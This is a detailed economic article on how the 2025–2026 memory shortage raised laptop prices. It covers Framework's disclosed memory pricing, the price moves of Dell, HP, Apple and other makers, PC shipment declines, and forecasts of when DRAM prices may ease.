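With the first method, the laptop's price stays the same for two months and then rises by a large amount. With the second, it rises in small steps and is still rising after four months. The company has paid the same amount for its memory in both cases.

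A laptop maker with eight weeks' stock of memory modules bought at €100 each could also base its prices on the €200 that a replacement costs. Economists tend to prefer this, since each module the company uses now has to be replaced at the new price. If it builds 1,000 laptops a week with one module each and keeps charging for €100 modules, it must find an extra €800,000 to replace the stock it uses over the eight weeks. If it raises prices immediately, it collects that €800,000 from its customers, as a profit on modules it bought before the price rose. A competitor that has old stock and wants to gain customers can then undercut it, at least until the old stock runs out.

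In its September release, TrendForce reported that brands across the industry had bought parts early, and that this cheaper stock was temporarily holding down shop prices and protecting margins. It expected the prices of new products to increasingly reflect current part prices as the stock ran down in one region after another.

### Why prices can rise after supply eases

By the same arithmetic, a laptop maker's costs can rise while memory is getting cheaper. In the weighted-average example, the stock is worth €166 per module after eight weeks. If the price of new modules then falls by €5 a week, to €195, €190 and so on, the average keeps rising for five more weeks because each delivery still costs more than the average in the warehouse. The average peaks at about €174 in week 13, when a new module costs €175. If the company used its oldest stock first, its costs would start to fall even later,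 because it would not reach the first €195 module until eight weeks after buying it.

Stocks of finished laptops add to the delay. In the autumn of 2025, Asus reported about four months of stock in all. At that level, memory bought in October may not reach a customer until February, and assembly and shipping add more time.

"Easing" can also mean that memory is easier to get, even if it isn't cheaper. Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, saw the first signs of better availability in September 2026, but Acer still expected PC prices to rise by 5–20% in the fourth quarter because higher purchase costs take time to reach finished PCs, as Ernicke reported.

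Most forecasts from late 2026 predicted that memory prices would, at best, rise more slowly. TrendForce expects average prices for general-purpose DRAM to rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). For 2027 it forecasts rises of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. If every quarter comes out in the middle of its range, DRAM will cost about 34% more at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026. Even at the bottom of every range, it will cost 19% more.

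Weak demand for laptops hasn't done much so far to stop memory prices from rising, because memory makers can sell to data centers instead. TrendForce put the fourth-quarter rise for PC memory at 13–18%, although it expected notebook shipments to fall by 9% after a 14% fall in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PC DRAM prices jump 13%-18% in Q4 as notebook demand collapses* (2026).

A given percentage rise in memory prices also adds more to the cost of a laptop than it used to. When memory was 15% of the parts bill, a 10% rise added 1.5% to the total. Now that memory is 40% of HP's parts bill, the same rise adds 4%. HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, told analysts in August that she expected the company's input costs to rise more slowly in its 2027 financial year, according to Alspach (2026) in *HP Expects ‘Slower Rate’ Of Memory Cost Increases From Now On*. Even so, laptop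 prices could keep rising by similar amounts.

When memory gets cheaper, sellers may be slower to pass on the savings than they were to pass on the costs. Nguyen and Thevenot (2026), in *Pumps and Plates*, studied fuel, wheat and rice prices in many countries over two decades and found that price increases were more likely to reach consumers than decreases. Williams and colleagues concluded from earlier research that such differences exist in the short run but don't last. Both findings could apply to laptops, since sellers with expensive stock have reason to delay price cuts for a few months but not for a few years.

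## How other PC makers passed on the cost

Few PC makers reveal what they pay for memory. Framework, an American company whose laptops are easy to repair and upgrade, has disclosed more than most. In *Navigating the volatile silicon market* (2026), its chief executive, Nirav Patel, has logged and explained the company's price changes since December 2025.

Framework sells finished laptops and a "DIY Edition", whose buyers install the memory and SSD themselves. They can order these parts with the laptop or buy them elsewhere. Framework therefore lists a separate price for memory, which most brands include in the price of the laptop.

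### Framework's monthly increases

In November 2025 Framework stopped selling standalone memory modules, to keep scalpers from buying them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Laptop maker Framework announces another immediate memory price hike*. Customers could still order memory with a laptop, but Framework began requiring them to return the memory if they returned the laptop, so that scalpers couldn't order both and keep only the memory. Framework needed these rules because its modules were much cheaper than the same ones elsewhere.

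Framework charged $40 for an 8 GB DDR5 module in September 2025. It raised its DDR5 prices by 50% in December, which took the module to $60, and less than two weeks later the module cost $80, as Wccftech reported in *Framework Announces Another Memory Price Hike*. By February 2026 it cost $130, according to Ars Technica's *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes* (2026), and a 96 GB kit of two modules had risen from $480 to $1,340. The price per gigabyte went from $5 for both products to about $16 for the 8 GB module and about $14 for the kit.

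Patel says Framework sets these prices as close as it can to the weighted average cost of the modules it has bought. Cheaper modules from earlier purchases held the average down for a while. When they ran out in March, the price rose again, to $13–18 per gigabyte depending on the size of the module. DDR5 prices then hardly changed until the summer. German shop prices had levelled off about two months earlier, so Framework's customers were protected only briefly.

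Framework raised the price of at least one product every month from December to February, as Ars Technica noted, and Patel's log shows the monthly increases continuing through July. Different parts became more expensive at different times. Framework sold some of its SSDs left from 2025 far below the market price until May, when it began to replace them with drives that cost several times as much. It also had desktop PCs built with cheaper memory. Cheap stock runs out faster when competitors have already raised their prices, and large corporate orders helped to use up the 128 GB version. Framework had to raise that version's price in May without waiting for the next monthly update.

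### A broken forecast and a refund

Framework promised to honor the agreed price for customers who pre-ordered. This was risky for the Laptop 13 Pro, because Framework took orders before it had bought all the memory. The laptop uses LPCAMM2, a newer removable module with the low-power DRAM that many thin laptops have soldered in place. Framework had expected the module's cost to rise by a low-to-mid double-digit percentage between the second and third quarters of 2026, but in July its supplier asked for more than twice the earlier price.

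Framework had enough modules for all its existing orders, but too few of the larger ones. It filled the earliest orders as agreed. Later customers who had ordered 64 GB got 32 GB, and many who had ordered 32 GB got 16 GB, both at the original price of the smaller module. Patel said that absorbing the whole increase would have put the company at real financial risk.

Framework charged new customers $800 for 32 GB of RAM and $1,600 for 64 GB, according to Notebookcheck's *Framework nearly doubles Laptop 13 Pro RAM prices overnight*. Patel said this price, $25 per gigabyte, was still below what the new modules cost Framework. The 16 GB module stayed at $239, about $15 per gigabyte, while older stock lasted.

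On 8 September Framework announced that it had found a limited quantity of 32 GB and 64 GB modules from Micron at a lower cost. It refunded the difference to customers who had already received a laptop at the higher memory price. It also cut the price for customers still waiting in the first ten batches and let them change how much memory they had ordered. A second shipment at the same cost let it extend the lower price to all remaining and new orders on 29 September. The memory still cost more than when Framework first took orders for the laptop.

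The refund went beyond Framework's earlier commitment to lower prices when its costs fell. Framework sells directly to customers and knows what each of them paid, so it can give refunds much more easily than a brand that sells through shops. The relief was also narrow, as the same 29 September update raised the price of several finished laptops with ordinary DDR5. On 6 November, Framework also raised the price of 16, 32 and 48 GB DDR5 modules because it had used up some of its cheaper stock.

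Outsiders can't check what Framework pays for memory, but they can compare its module prices with those in shops. Framework tells customers to buy elsewhere if they find a better price, which leaves it little room to overcharge. In December 2025 it said it would add a link to a price comparison site to its order page. In November 2026 it said its 16 GB and 32 GB modules were within the range of shop prices and its 48 GB modules were cheaper.

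### Dell, Lenovo, HP and Asus

Business Insider obtained a leaked internal list of Dell's first price increases, and Asianet Newsable's *Dell To Hike Commercial PC Prices Next Week* (2025) relayed the main figures. From 17 December 2025, Dell Pro and Pro Max computers with 32 GB of memory would cost $130 to $230 more. A Dell employee put the increase at 10–30%, depending on the customer's contract. These increases were for business customers, as TrendForce noted in *Dell Reportedly Plans 10–30% Hikes on Commercial PCs From Dec. 17* (2025), so they do not show that Dell laptops in shops became 30% more expensive.

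Dell's increase of $130 to $230 looks ordinary next to the rise in memory prices, though whether it fairly reflected Dell's extra cost depends on how the company bought its memory. At the module prices TrendForce relayed, 32 GB cost $80 in July and $280 more by November. At Framework's prices, 32 GB rose by about $160 between September and late December.

Dell's price increase looks high next to the rise in Acer's costs. That autumn, Acer's chief executive, Jason Chen, reported a 30–50% rise in memory prices, which raised the total cost of a PC's parts by only 2–3%, according to *Acer and Asus will also pass on surging memory costs* in PC Gamer. If Dell's memory costs had risen by the same percentage from $80, it would have paid at most $40 more for 32 GB. Dell may have bought at worse prices than Acer, or it may have set its new prices with its next round of contracts in mind. Planning ahead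 would have been prudent, since HP told investors in February that its memory costs were roughly doubling from one quarter to the next.

Dell also gave customers less time to decide and less certainty about the final bill. Companies that ordered in December for later delivery could not count on the current price, according to TechRadar's *Dell reportedly preparing massive price hikes for commercial clients*. The following spring, BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg's *Important information regarding hardware purchases via the Dell framework agreement* told staff at the German university that Dell would raise PC and laptop prices from 31 March 2026 and that its online quotes were now valid for only 14 days. This limit is a particular problem for public institutions, many of which need longer than two weeks to approve a purchase.

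Lenovo stockpiled memory, Bloomberg reported in *Tech Firms From Dell to HP Warn of Memory Chip Squeeze* (2025), but it too warned customers that its existing quotes would expire, according to ITdaily's *Dell first out of the gate with PC price increases, Lenovo follows*. Asus's co-chief executive Samson Hu and Acer's Chen both said the industry agreed that PC prices would follow memory costs. Hu thought memory prices might begin to stabilize in the first half of 2026, which proved too optimistic.

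Enrique Lores, then HP's chief executive, told investors in late 2025 that the company had enough memory in stock to last until the spring. After that, HP would look for more suppliers, offer PCs with less memory and charge more for those with a lot of it, according to ITdaily's *Reduced Memory, Higher Prices*. By June 2026, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus had raised prices or reduced the memory in their products, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Even Apple supply chain maestro Tim Cook couldn’t dodge the memory chip* for Fortune.

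HP's accounts give some idea of what its customers paid. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its consumer PC revenue fell by 7% and shipments fell by 31%, according to the company's press release in TechPowerUp's *HP Inc. Reports Fiscal 2026 Full Year and Fourth Quarter Results*. Revenue per consumer PC therefore rose by about 35%. Business PC revenue rose by 23% while shipments fell by 28%, so revenue per business PC rose by about 71%.

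Changes in the mix of PCs that HP sold also affected those percentages, and probably explain part of the gap between 35% and 71%. HP's finance chief, Karen Parkhill, described a significant shift toward premium business PCs and workstations (Alspach, 2026, *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). Consumers with a fixed budget may have accepted less memory instead.

### Apple blames the memory makers

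Apple raised its prices later than most because it had a large stock of components, according to Windows Central's *Framework Laptop's price decrease comes with a jab at Apple*. On 25 June 2026 it raised the price of a MacBook Pro from $1,699 to $1,999 and the price of its budget laptop, the MacBook Neo, from $599 to $699, without changing either machine.

The two increases are 18% and 17%. Adding the same number of dollars to both laptops would have raised the Neo's price by a much larger percentage than the MacBook Pro's. Apple may have wanted to keep its percentage margin, or it may have added more to the MacBook Pro's price because that laptop contains more memory and storage. The prices alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

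Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said that "the memory guys are passing along huge price increases". Rißka's *Höhere Preise für Produkte* contrasts this with an account given the same week by Sumit Sadana, Micron's chief business officer. Sadana said that a couple of customers had pushed very hard for low prices during the last glut. Memory makers lost money as a result and stopped much of their investment in 2023, and new factories take years to build. Sadana did not name Apple, but Rißka notes that in 2022 Apple was negotiating with the Chinese maker YMTC for cheaper flash memory.

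Sadana's argument helps explain why the industry has too few factories, though memory makers would have cut investment in a glut even with more generous customers. It does not explain Micron's current prices. Micron had just reported a quarterly profit of $28.24 billion, almost as much as Apple's $29.35 billion. Cook's explanation is incomplete too. Apple's costs had risen, but a company with its profits could have absorbed the extra cost for longer. The American senator Bernie Sanders made this point when he called the price increases corporate greed.

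On the day Apple raised its prices, Framework lowered the price of a fast SSD and made fun of Apple online. It later said the timing was a coincidence. The price fell because Framework switched to a different drive made by ADATA, so the cut is not evidence that SSDs in general were getting cheaper.

### Announced, forecast and observed prices

Acer's Jason Chen forecast on 19 September 2026 that PC prices would rise by an average of 5–20% in the fourth quarter, according to *宏碁：存储短缺部分缓解，2027年下半年PC价格或将反转* from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体. That would add $50 to $200 to a $1,000 laptop. Chen also said that suppliers of all kinds of parts were still raising prices, in some cases without a good reason, as Lee (2026) reported in *Chinese memory supply is disruptive to pricing, Acer's Jason Chen says*.

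Chen sees the quotes that Acer's suppliers send, so his forecast deserves some weight. But its range covers both a routine adjustment and a severe increase, and Acer benefits if customers buy before prices rise. News reports often list such predictions alongside planned increases and prices that customers have paid, although these are different kinds of evidence.

| Product | Date | Change | Kind of figure |
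|---|---|---|---|
| Framework's 8 GB module | September 2025 to February 2026 | $40 to $130 | Price in its shop |
| Dell business PCs with 32 GB | December 2025 | +$130 to $230 | Plan on a leaked list |
| Apple MacBook Pro | June 2026 | $1,699 to $1,999 | Price in its shop |
| HP consumer PCs | August to October 2026, compared with a year earlier | +35% | Revenue per PC |
| HP business PCs | August to October 2026, compared with a year earlier | +71% | Revenue per PC |
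| PCs in general, according to Acer | Fourth quarter of 2026 | +5% to 20% | Forecast |

List prices are also a poor guide to what large customers pay, because those customers negotiate discounts. Dell could have raised prices for business customers without changing its list prices, by giving them smaller discounts when they renewed their contracts.

### Less computer for the same money

Cheap laptops had less memory by June 2026, and there had been some warning of this. Chen had said in December 2025 that laptops with 16 GB might become harder to find than those with 8 GB, and Lores had planned to hold some of HP's prices steady by reducing memory.

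At Framework's February price, removing 8 GB of memory from a laptop saved $130. If a brand had kept a laptop at $500 but cut its memory from 16 GB to 8 GB, a buyer who needed 16 GB would have had to pay about $630, or 26% more. The buyer could only have added the memory if the laptop had a free slot for a second module. If the memory was soldered, the buyer would have needed a more expensive model.

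Companies can save on storage in the same way. When Microsoft raised the price of its Xbox game console by $100 to $150 in June 2026, it also stopped selling the 2-terabyte version. Framework paused production of a 250 GB plug-in storage card because the flash memory would have cost many times the original price.

PC makers can also drop their cheapest models, as Schenker planned to do with its Value Editions. Someone who wanted the cheapest version then has to pay more for the next one up, even if that model's price hasn't changed. This makes inflation harder to measure, because statisticians need the price of the same product on two dates.

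Framework lets customers buy its DIY Edition laptops without memory. This lowers the price of the laptop but leaves buyers to supply their own memory, which they may find for less elsewhere or take from an older machine. Only reusing memory avoids the shortage completely, and the old modules have to fit, so modules from a laptop that predates DDR5 won't work in a DDR5 laptop.

Some changes reduce costs without taking anything obvious away from the buyer. Framework's finished laptops used to come mainly with Western Digital SSDs, which are now sold under the SanDisk name. In May 2026 the company was also testing drives from ADATA and Phison so that it could buy whatever was available. Customers may get an equally good drive, but two people who order the same laptop may no longer receive the same parts.

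### Motherboards and incomplete pass-through

The makers of motherboards, the main circuit boards of desktop PCs, seem to have raised their prices by only about 3% on average in August 2026, although their production costs had risen by at least 10%. These figures come from Schräer (2026), *Mainboard-Preise vor weiterem Anstieg*, which cites a single Chinese trade source. Asus, Gigabyte and MSI have not confirmed further increases.

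The extra cost came from parts other than memory. Bare circuit boards reportedly cost 15–50% more, capacitors about 50% more and Wi-Fi modules 10–20% more. MSI raised prices across its whole range, while Asus and Gigabyte mainly raised them on selected models that sell in large numbers.

The share of the cost increase that the makers passed on depends on their markup, because the 3% rise applies to their prices and the 10% rise to their production costs. Suppose a motherboard costs €100 to make and its maker sells it for €130. A 10% rise in the cost is €10 and a 3% rise in the price is €3.90, so the pass-through is 39%, not the 30% obtained by dividing 3% by 10%. For a 3% price rise to cover the whole cost increase, the maker's price would have to be more than three times the production cost, which is implausible in such a competitive business.

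The motherboard makers may have needed more time to pass on the cost, because they may still have had stock made with cheaper parts. Schräer expects them to pass on more of it later. But motherboards sell mainly to people who build their own PCs and also have to buy expensive memory, so the makers have reason to absorb part of the cost rather than risk losing customers.

### Did PC makers overcharge for memory?

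Framework accused Dell and Apple of "gouging customers" over memory prices before it raised its own by 50%, according to PC Gamer's *Framework raises its memory prices by 50%*. Neither Dell nor Apple appears to have replied publicly. Framework competes with both, so its accusation needs checking against their prices and profits.

The case against Apple rests on the price of extra memory. In late December 2025 Framework charged $10 per gigabyte, close to what it paid, and said that Apple charged $25. At those prices, an extra 16 GB cost $160 from Framework and $400 from Apple. The two prices are hard to compare exactly because Apple uses a different kind of memory and builds it into the computer. But Apple is one of the world's largest buyers of memory, so it is very unlikely that it was paying anything close to $25 per gigabyte at the time.

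This suggests a high markup, but Apple did not need the shortage to charge it. Apple's general price increase came six months later. In July 2026, Framework itself charged $25 per gigabyte for LPCAMM2 and said this did not cover its costs. So a price that looked excessive in December could have been below the cost of similar memory by the summer, at least for a small company. Customers might reasonably object to Apple's usual memory prices, but that is a different complaint from profiteering in a shortage.

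Dell and HP publish the profits of their PC businesses separately, which allows a better test. Dell's figures come from 凤凰网's *戴尔第三财季营收549亿美元增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元、订单积压1323亿* (2026), a Chinese summary of Dell's accounts. The table shows changes from a year earlier, and the amounts and margins marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Quarter to the end of October 2026 | Dell's PC business | HP's PC business |
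|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $12.9 billion, up 3% | $11.8 billion, up 14% |
| Operating profit | $704 million, down 6% | about $354 million, down about 41% |
| Operating margin a year earlier | about 6.0% | 5.8% |
| Operating margin | about 5.5% | 3.0% |

Both companies' margins fell, and HP's almost halved, which suggests that neither was using the shortage to overcharge customers for PCs as a whole. HP had warned in February that its PC profits would suffer for the rest of its financial year, after price increases and cost cuts had protected its margins in the previous quarter. A tariff refund supplied 15 cents of HP's 83 cents of adjusted earnings per share in the October quarter, so its underlying result was weaker than it looked.

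The evidence is stronger for HP than for Dell. HP shipped 29% fewer PCs, and its profit on each one fell. Dell does not normally publish the number of PCs it sells, but if its shipments fell by more than 6%, its profit per PC rose even though its total profit declined. If they fell by 10%, for example, Dell earned about 4% more per PC than a year before.

A PC maker can also overcharge for upgrades while keeping a low average margin. At HP's 3% margin, a $1,000 PC earns $30. If one customer in three paid $90 too much for extra memory, those overcharges would account for HP's entire profit. Dell's December price list gives some reason to suspect that much of its increase came from upgrades, because computers with more memory and storage went up most. But those computers also contained more of the parts whose cost had risen. Only a list of Dell's purchase prices would show whether it overcharged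 for upgrades.

Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, said that its server and storage business now brought in the vast majority of the company's profit and growth (Dell Technologies, 2026). That business earned $7.1 billion on revenue of $42 billion, a margin of about 17%, up from about 12% a year earlier. The margin may have risen because Dell raised server prices faster than its costs rose, or because it used memory it had bought more cheaply. Dell's margin on PCs was between 5% and 6%, so it has a good reason to give servers priority when memory is scarce.

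## How PC sales responded and when prices may fall

PC makers sold far fewer machines in the second half of 2026, and IDC expects the decline to continue. In December it forecast shipments of 255 million PCs in 2026, down 13.9%, and 227 million in 2027, down another 11.2%, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005*. It expects shipments to grow 4% in 2028, which would still leave them about a fifth below their 2025 level.

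IDC at first underestimated how far PC shipments would fall. In November 2025 it expected them to shrink by only 2.4% in 2026, but early in the new year it raised this to 11.3%, as MacTech (2026) reported. In February IDC (2026) still thought the market would level off in 2027. The research firm Omdia forecast a 12% fall to 245 million PCs, according to ICTbusiness' *PC Shipments Forecast to Decline 12 Percent in 2026*. IDC counted about 296 million PCs for 2025 and Omdia about 278 million, so their percentages are easier to compare than their totals.

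### Early buying and the slump that followed

Almost all of the decline came after June. The table's figures for the first three quarters come from IDC's reports. The fourth-quarter figure is IDC's December forecast for the full year minus those three quarters, and it is rough because IDC revises its older figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | PCs shipped | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.6 million | +2.5% |
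| Second | about 69 million | −3.8% |
| Third | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Fourth (implied) | about 58 million | about −29% |

IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes much of the third-quarter drop to purchases that PC makers and shops made early in the year to avoid later price rises. IDC counts a PC as shipped when it goes to a distributor, a shop or a customer, so an unsold laptop in a shop already counts.

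Suppose customers normally buy 100 PCs a quarter, and higher prices reduce this to 85 from July. If ten customers who would have bought in the third quarter hurry to buy in the second, and shops add ten PCs to their stock, makers ship 120 in the second quarter. In the third they ship only 65, because those ten customers already have their PCs and the shops sell their extra stock first. Shipments are 35% lower than a year earlier, although demand has fallen by only 15%. In the fourth quarter shipments rise to 85.

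Households and companies both had good reason to buy early, though IDC does not say how many did. A company with an expiring quote from Dell could save money by ordering at once, and so could a student who needed a laptop by the autumn anyway.

Early buying can explain only part of the decline. Moving purchases from autumn to spring doesn't change the total for the year, which IDC expects to be 13.9% lower. Shops should also have sold some of their surplus by the fourth quarter, yet IDC's forecast implies a larger fall then than in the third. HP's 29% fall in shipments in the three months to October makes this believable.

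Small brands lost sales first. In the first quarter, shipments by companies outside the five largest fell by 6.2% while the market grew, according to Bouchard and Ngatia (2026) of IDC. In the second quarter, they fell by 10.5%, while shipments by the five largest together fell by about 3%, according to preliminary figures from Ubrani and Bouchard (2026). IDC had predicted this shift toward big brands at the start of the year, and it fits small builders' accounts of being last in the queue for memory.

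### The end of Windows 10 support

PC sales would probably have fallen a little in 2026 even with cheap memory. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many companies replaced their old PCs before then. IDC (2025) reported that Japanese companies were replacing theirs quickly and expected growth to slow the following year, since companies that bought new PCs in 2025 would not need more in 2026.

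IDC already knew about Windows 10 when it predicted a 2.4% decline in November 2025, so its forecast helps separate the effect of Windows 10 from that of memory prices. The difference between 2.4% and 13.9% is 11.5 percentage points, or about 34 million PCs, and most of it is probably due to memory prices.

This estimate may be too low, because memory prices were already rising in November 2025 and IDC may have included some of their effect in its 2.4%. It may also be too high, because IDC attributes the later decline partly to logistical problems and a weakening economy, and processors were scarce for part of the year.

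Many people still had Windows 10 PCs that needed replacing, which could also have helped sales in 2026. Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026* lists those replacements among the things that should have increased demand, along with "AI PCs", which have a processor for running AI programs on the machine itself. Memory became expensive just as PC makers hoped to benefit from both.

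A memory shortage can also reduce shipments directly, by stopping a company from building PCs that customers want. IDC mentions such limits but also reports that distributors and shops were worried about having too many PCs. By the autumn, weak demand seems to have been the larger problem, at least in shops.

### Average prices and the disappearing cheap laptop

The average PC sold for 34.8% more in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and the average Windows laptop in North America for 60.5% more, according to IDC figures in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* (Brecher, 2026). Brecher published the figures on 3 December, so they must include an estimate for the rest of the quarter. Both increases are far above the 6–8% that Tech Newsday reported as IDC's early pessimistic case for 2026.

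The average selling price can rise faster than the price of any single laptop if sales shift toward expensive models. Suppose a shop sells five laptops at $500 and five at $1,000, an average of $750. Both models then go up by 20%, to $600 and $1,200, and the shop sells two of the cheaper model and six of the more expensive one. The average is now $1,050, which is 40% higher. Some of the 60.5% rise in IDC's figures must come from this shift, because cheap laptops have lost the most sales.

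IDC described PC makers as "decapitating" the low end of the market to protect their profits. In the United States, budget PCs were under the most pressure, which helped Dell become the largest seller, according to Omdia research reported in *U.S PC shipments drop 7%, market isn't expected to bounce back* (Martindale, 2026). By early 2026, the memory and storage in a mainstream PC already cost $90 to $165 more than a year before. That increase is 18–33% of the price of a $500 laptop, and makers have little profit on such laptops to cover it.

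In June, IDC (2026) said some low-cost laptops had stayed on the market because other brands had to compete with Apple's MacBook Neo. Apple raised the Neo's price by $100 later that month.

In December, IDC advised people who needed a laptop to buy one during the holidays, as it might be their last chance to get a mainstream model at a budget price, with some 16 GB laptops selling for less than $500, Gangwar reported. IDC expects that by Christmas 2027 brands will have used up the memory and SSDs they bought at lower prices.

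IDC also forecasts that PC prices will rise by 15.7% in 2027, but shoppers may already have seen most of that increase. If prices stay at their fourth-quarter 2026 level throughout 2027, they will be 34.8% above those of late 2025. In June, IDC expected the average price for 2026 to be 17% higher than in 2025. If that was about right and prices were steady in 2025, the 2027 average will be about 15% above the 2026 average (134.8 ÷ 117 ≈ 1.15) without any new increases. If the 2026 average turns out higher, more of the 15.7% would have to come from new increases.

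Buyers as a whole are spending about as much on PCs as before. With 29% fewer machines at prices 34.8% higher, the industry's fourth-quarter revenue would be about 5% lower than a year earlier. HP and Dell both earned less from PCs in the quarter to October than a year earlier, although in September TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* had presented the higher prices as good for PC makers.

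### Whether weak PC sales make memory cheaper

A fall in PC sales does little to lower memory prices, because PCs use only part of the world's DRAM. If they use a fifth of it (again a round number for illustration), a 14% fall in PC shipments reduces total demand by a little under 3%. If PC makers also put 10% less memory in each machine, the reduction is about 4.5%, which data centers can easily make up by buying more.

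Weak demand helped to slow the price increases, as TrendForce had expected when it forecast that contract prices would rise 13–18% in the third quarter of 2026. The industry's DRAM revenue grew 24.5% that quarter, after growing 59.5% in the second, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…4분기 가격 상승폭 둔화 전망* (심, 2026). If prices rose as TrendForce expected, the industry also sold about 6–10% more memory. 심 reports a forecast that prices will rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, because of price caps in long-term agreements and the strain on PC and phone makers.

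The average price of a standard PC memory chip rose 5.77%, from $26 in September to a record $27.50 in October (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*). The record is compatible with forecasts of slower price growth, since prices can keep rising at a slower rate. The figures come from DRAMeXchange, a price-tracking service that belongs to TrendForce, which also forecast the slower growth.

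It is an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) chip of the older DDR4 type. At $27.50, it costs more per gigabyte than new DDR5 in shops, which is $20 to $22 based on the prices Gamers Nexus found for 64 GB. The most likely reason is that the big manufacturers have been winding down DDR4 production. The chip's price is a useful sign of the market's direction, but a poor measure of what memory adds to the cost of a new laptop.

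The chip's price rose again in November to another record, although weak PC demand made the increase smaller, according to *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026) in Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper. Edaily counts this as the eighth monthly rise in a row, whereas Rojas had called October's the nineteenth. They may be counting different things, such as months with a rise and months without a fall.

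Some customers had meanwhile stopped buying, in contrast to the panic buying of a year earlier. A number of companies, many of them Chinese, were postponing purchases because memory had become too expensive, as Edaily's *D램값 10개월 연속 사상 최고…中업체들 "너무 비싸" 구매 보류* (2026) reported, citing the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei. Spot prices were already falling as sellers cut them to clear their stock, but buyers held off in the hope of further cuts, according to 서 (2026), in *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'*.

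Spot prices often fall before contract prices do, so this drop could be an early sign of cheaper memory. But DDR4 fell the most, and cloud companies have little use for it. DDR5 for laptops competes with server memory for the same wafers, which gives manufacturers a reason not to cut its price.

The price of the ordinary NAND flash in memory cards and USB sticks fell in November for the first time in 23 months. It had become so expensive and hard to get that customers switched to other kinds of NAND, which pushed the price down. Laptop makers have no substitute for DRAM, so they can only use less of it.

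TrendForce expects NAND prices in general to start falling in 2027 as production expands and demand grows more slowly, according to Edaily's *내년 D램 공급난 지속…낸드는 가격 하락 전환 전망* (2026). It expects DRAM to remain in short supply throughout the year. Laptop makers may therefore see SSD prices ease well before memory prices do.

### Forecasts from sellers, buyers and analysts

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. TechSpot's *Acer CEO says PC prices could fall by 2027* gives forecasts from several company heads, and the table adds others from research firms and the consultancy Deloitte.

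| Who | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Kwak Noh-Jung, SK Hynix | Shortage at its worst in 2027, supply tight through 2030 | Sells memory |
| Simon Chen, ADATA | High prices for another decade | Sells memory modules |
| Jason Chen, Acer | PC prices peak in the first half of 2027, then start to fall | Buys memory |
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stabilize around mid-2027 | Sells research to the industry |
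| TrendForce | DRAM short through 2027, with ever smaller price rises | Sells research to the industry |
| IDC | Some relief in the second half of 2028 | Sells research to the industry |
| Deloitte | No meaningful new factory capacity before 2029 or 2030 | Sells advice to companies |

Memory sellers predict the longest shortages, while the shortest forecast comes from a buyer. Schenker, another buyer, is closer to the sellers in its warning about 2027 and beyond, but it gave that warning while explaining its own price rises.

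Some of these forecasts are more alike than they look. In November, Edaily's *반도체 가격 떨어져도 계약가 올랐다…비관론 정점* (2026) reported a prediction that Samsung's and SK Hynix's average DRAM price would be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. This sounds much steeper than TrendForce's forecast of ever smaller quarterly increases.

But the 2026 average includes the cheaper months at the start of the year. If the first quarter's price is 100, applying IDC's 47% rise for the second quarter and the middle of TrendForce's ranges for the third and fourth brings it to 191 at the end of 2026, with an average of 152 for the year. If the price stayed at that level through 2027, the 2027 average would be 26% higher than the 2026 average. With the small increases TrendForce forecasts, it would be about 43% higher. The result is approximate because the figures cover slightly different kinds of DRAM, but a 40% rise in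 the annual average roughly matches TrendForce's forecast of slowing increases.

Kwak's forecast also differs from Jason Chen's because it is about the supply of memory, not the price of PCs. Memory for AI and servers could stay scarce until 2030 while ordinary laptop memory becomes cheaper from late 2027.

### Acer's quarrel with its suppliers

According to Lee, Jason Chen told DigiTimes in September 2026 that only high-end DDR5 memory was tight and that processors were no longer in short supply. He expected PC prices to keep rising before starting to fall in the second half of 2027.

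TechSpot reports that Chen accused memory makers of milking the shortage, and that he thinks their talk of it lasting until 2030 has more to do with keeping their profit margins than with supply. The article's headline calls them "rivals", which sounds like other PC makers, but Lee's account also has Chen complaining about parts suppliers.

Chen has an interest in this too. A PC maker that believes memory will be scarce until 2030 will accept a long, expensive contract now, so Acer can negotiate better terms if its suppliers think it can wait. But his public forecast that PCs will get cheaper in late 2027 could also persuade some of Acer's customers to wait, which makes it a little more credible than a forecast that would only help Acer.

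The memory makers have the opposite incentive, because customers who expect years of scarcity are more likely to sign long agreements and pay deposits. But the makers' contracts suggest that they are less certain than they sound. Most of Micron's agreements set a maximum price as well as a minimum. A company that was sure of a shortage until 2030 would have little reason to give up higher prices in exchange for protection against low ones.

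The evidence from the following weeks is mixed. Falling spot prices and sellers with stock to clear support Chen's view that most kinds of memory were no longer scarce. But less than two weeks after he spoke, Schenker raised its prices again because the memory market had tightened considerably, and PC memory became more expensive in both October and November. Acer is much larger than Schenker and has been adopting Chinese memory, so it may well have been able to buy modules that Schenker could not.

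### What would settle the argument

Much of the disagreement is about AI. Kwak's forecast depends on cloud companies continuing to increase their purchases for several more years. Some of them have secured chips before they had the electricity or buildings to use them, as TechSpot noted in its article on IDC's December forecast. If these companies install what they have before ordering more, demand for memory could drop for a while even though AI keeps growing.

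The companies don't publish the share of the memory they have bought that is running in servers, which would be the best measurement. The stock held by memory makers is easier to follow, and KB Securities put it at less than ten days for Samsung and SK Hynix in September 2026. If it rises to several weeks and stays there while the factories keep running at full speed, customers have started to buy less than the industry makes.

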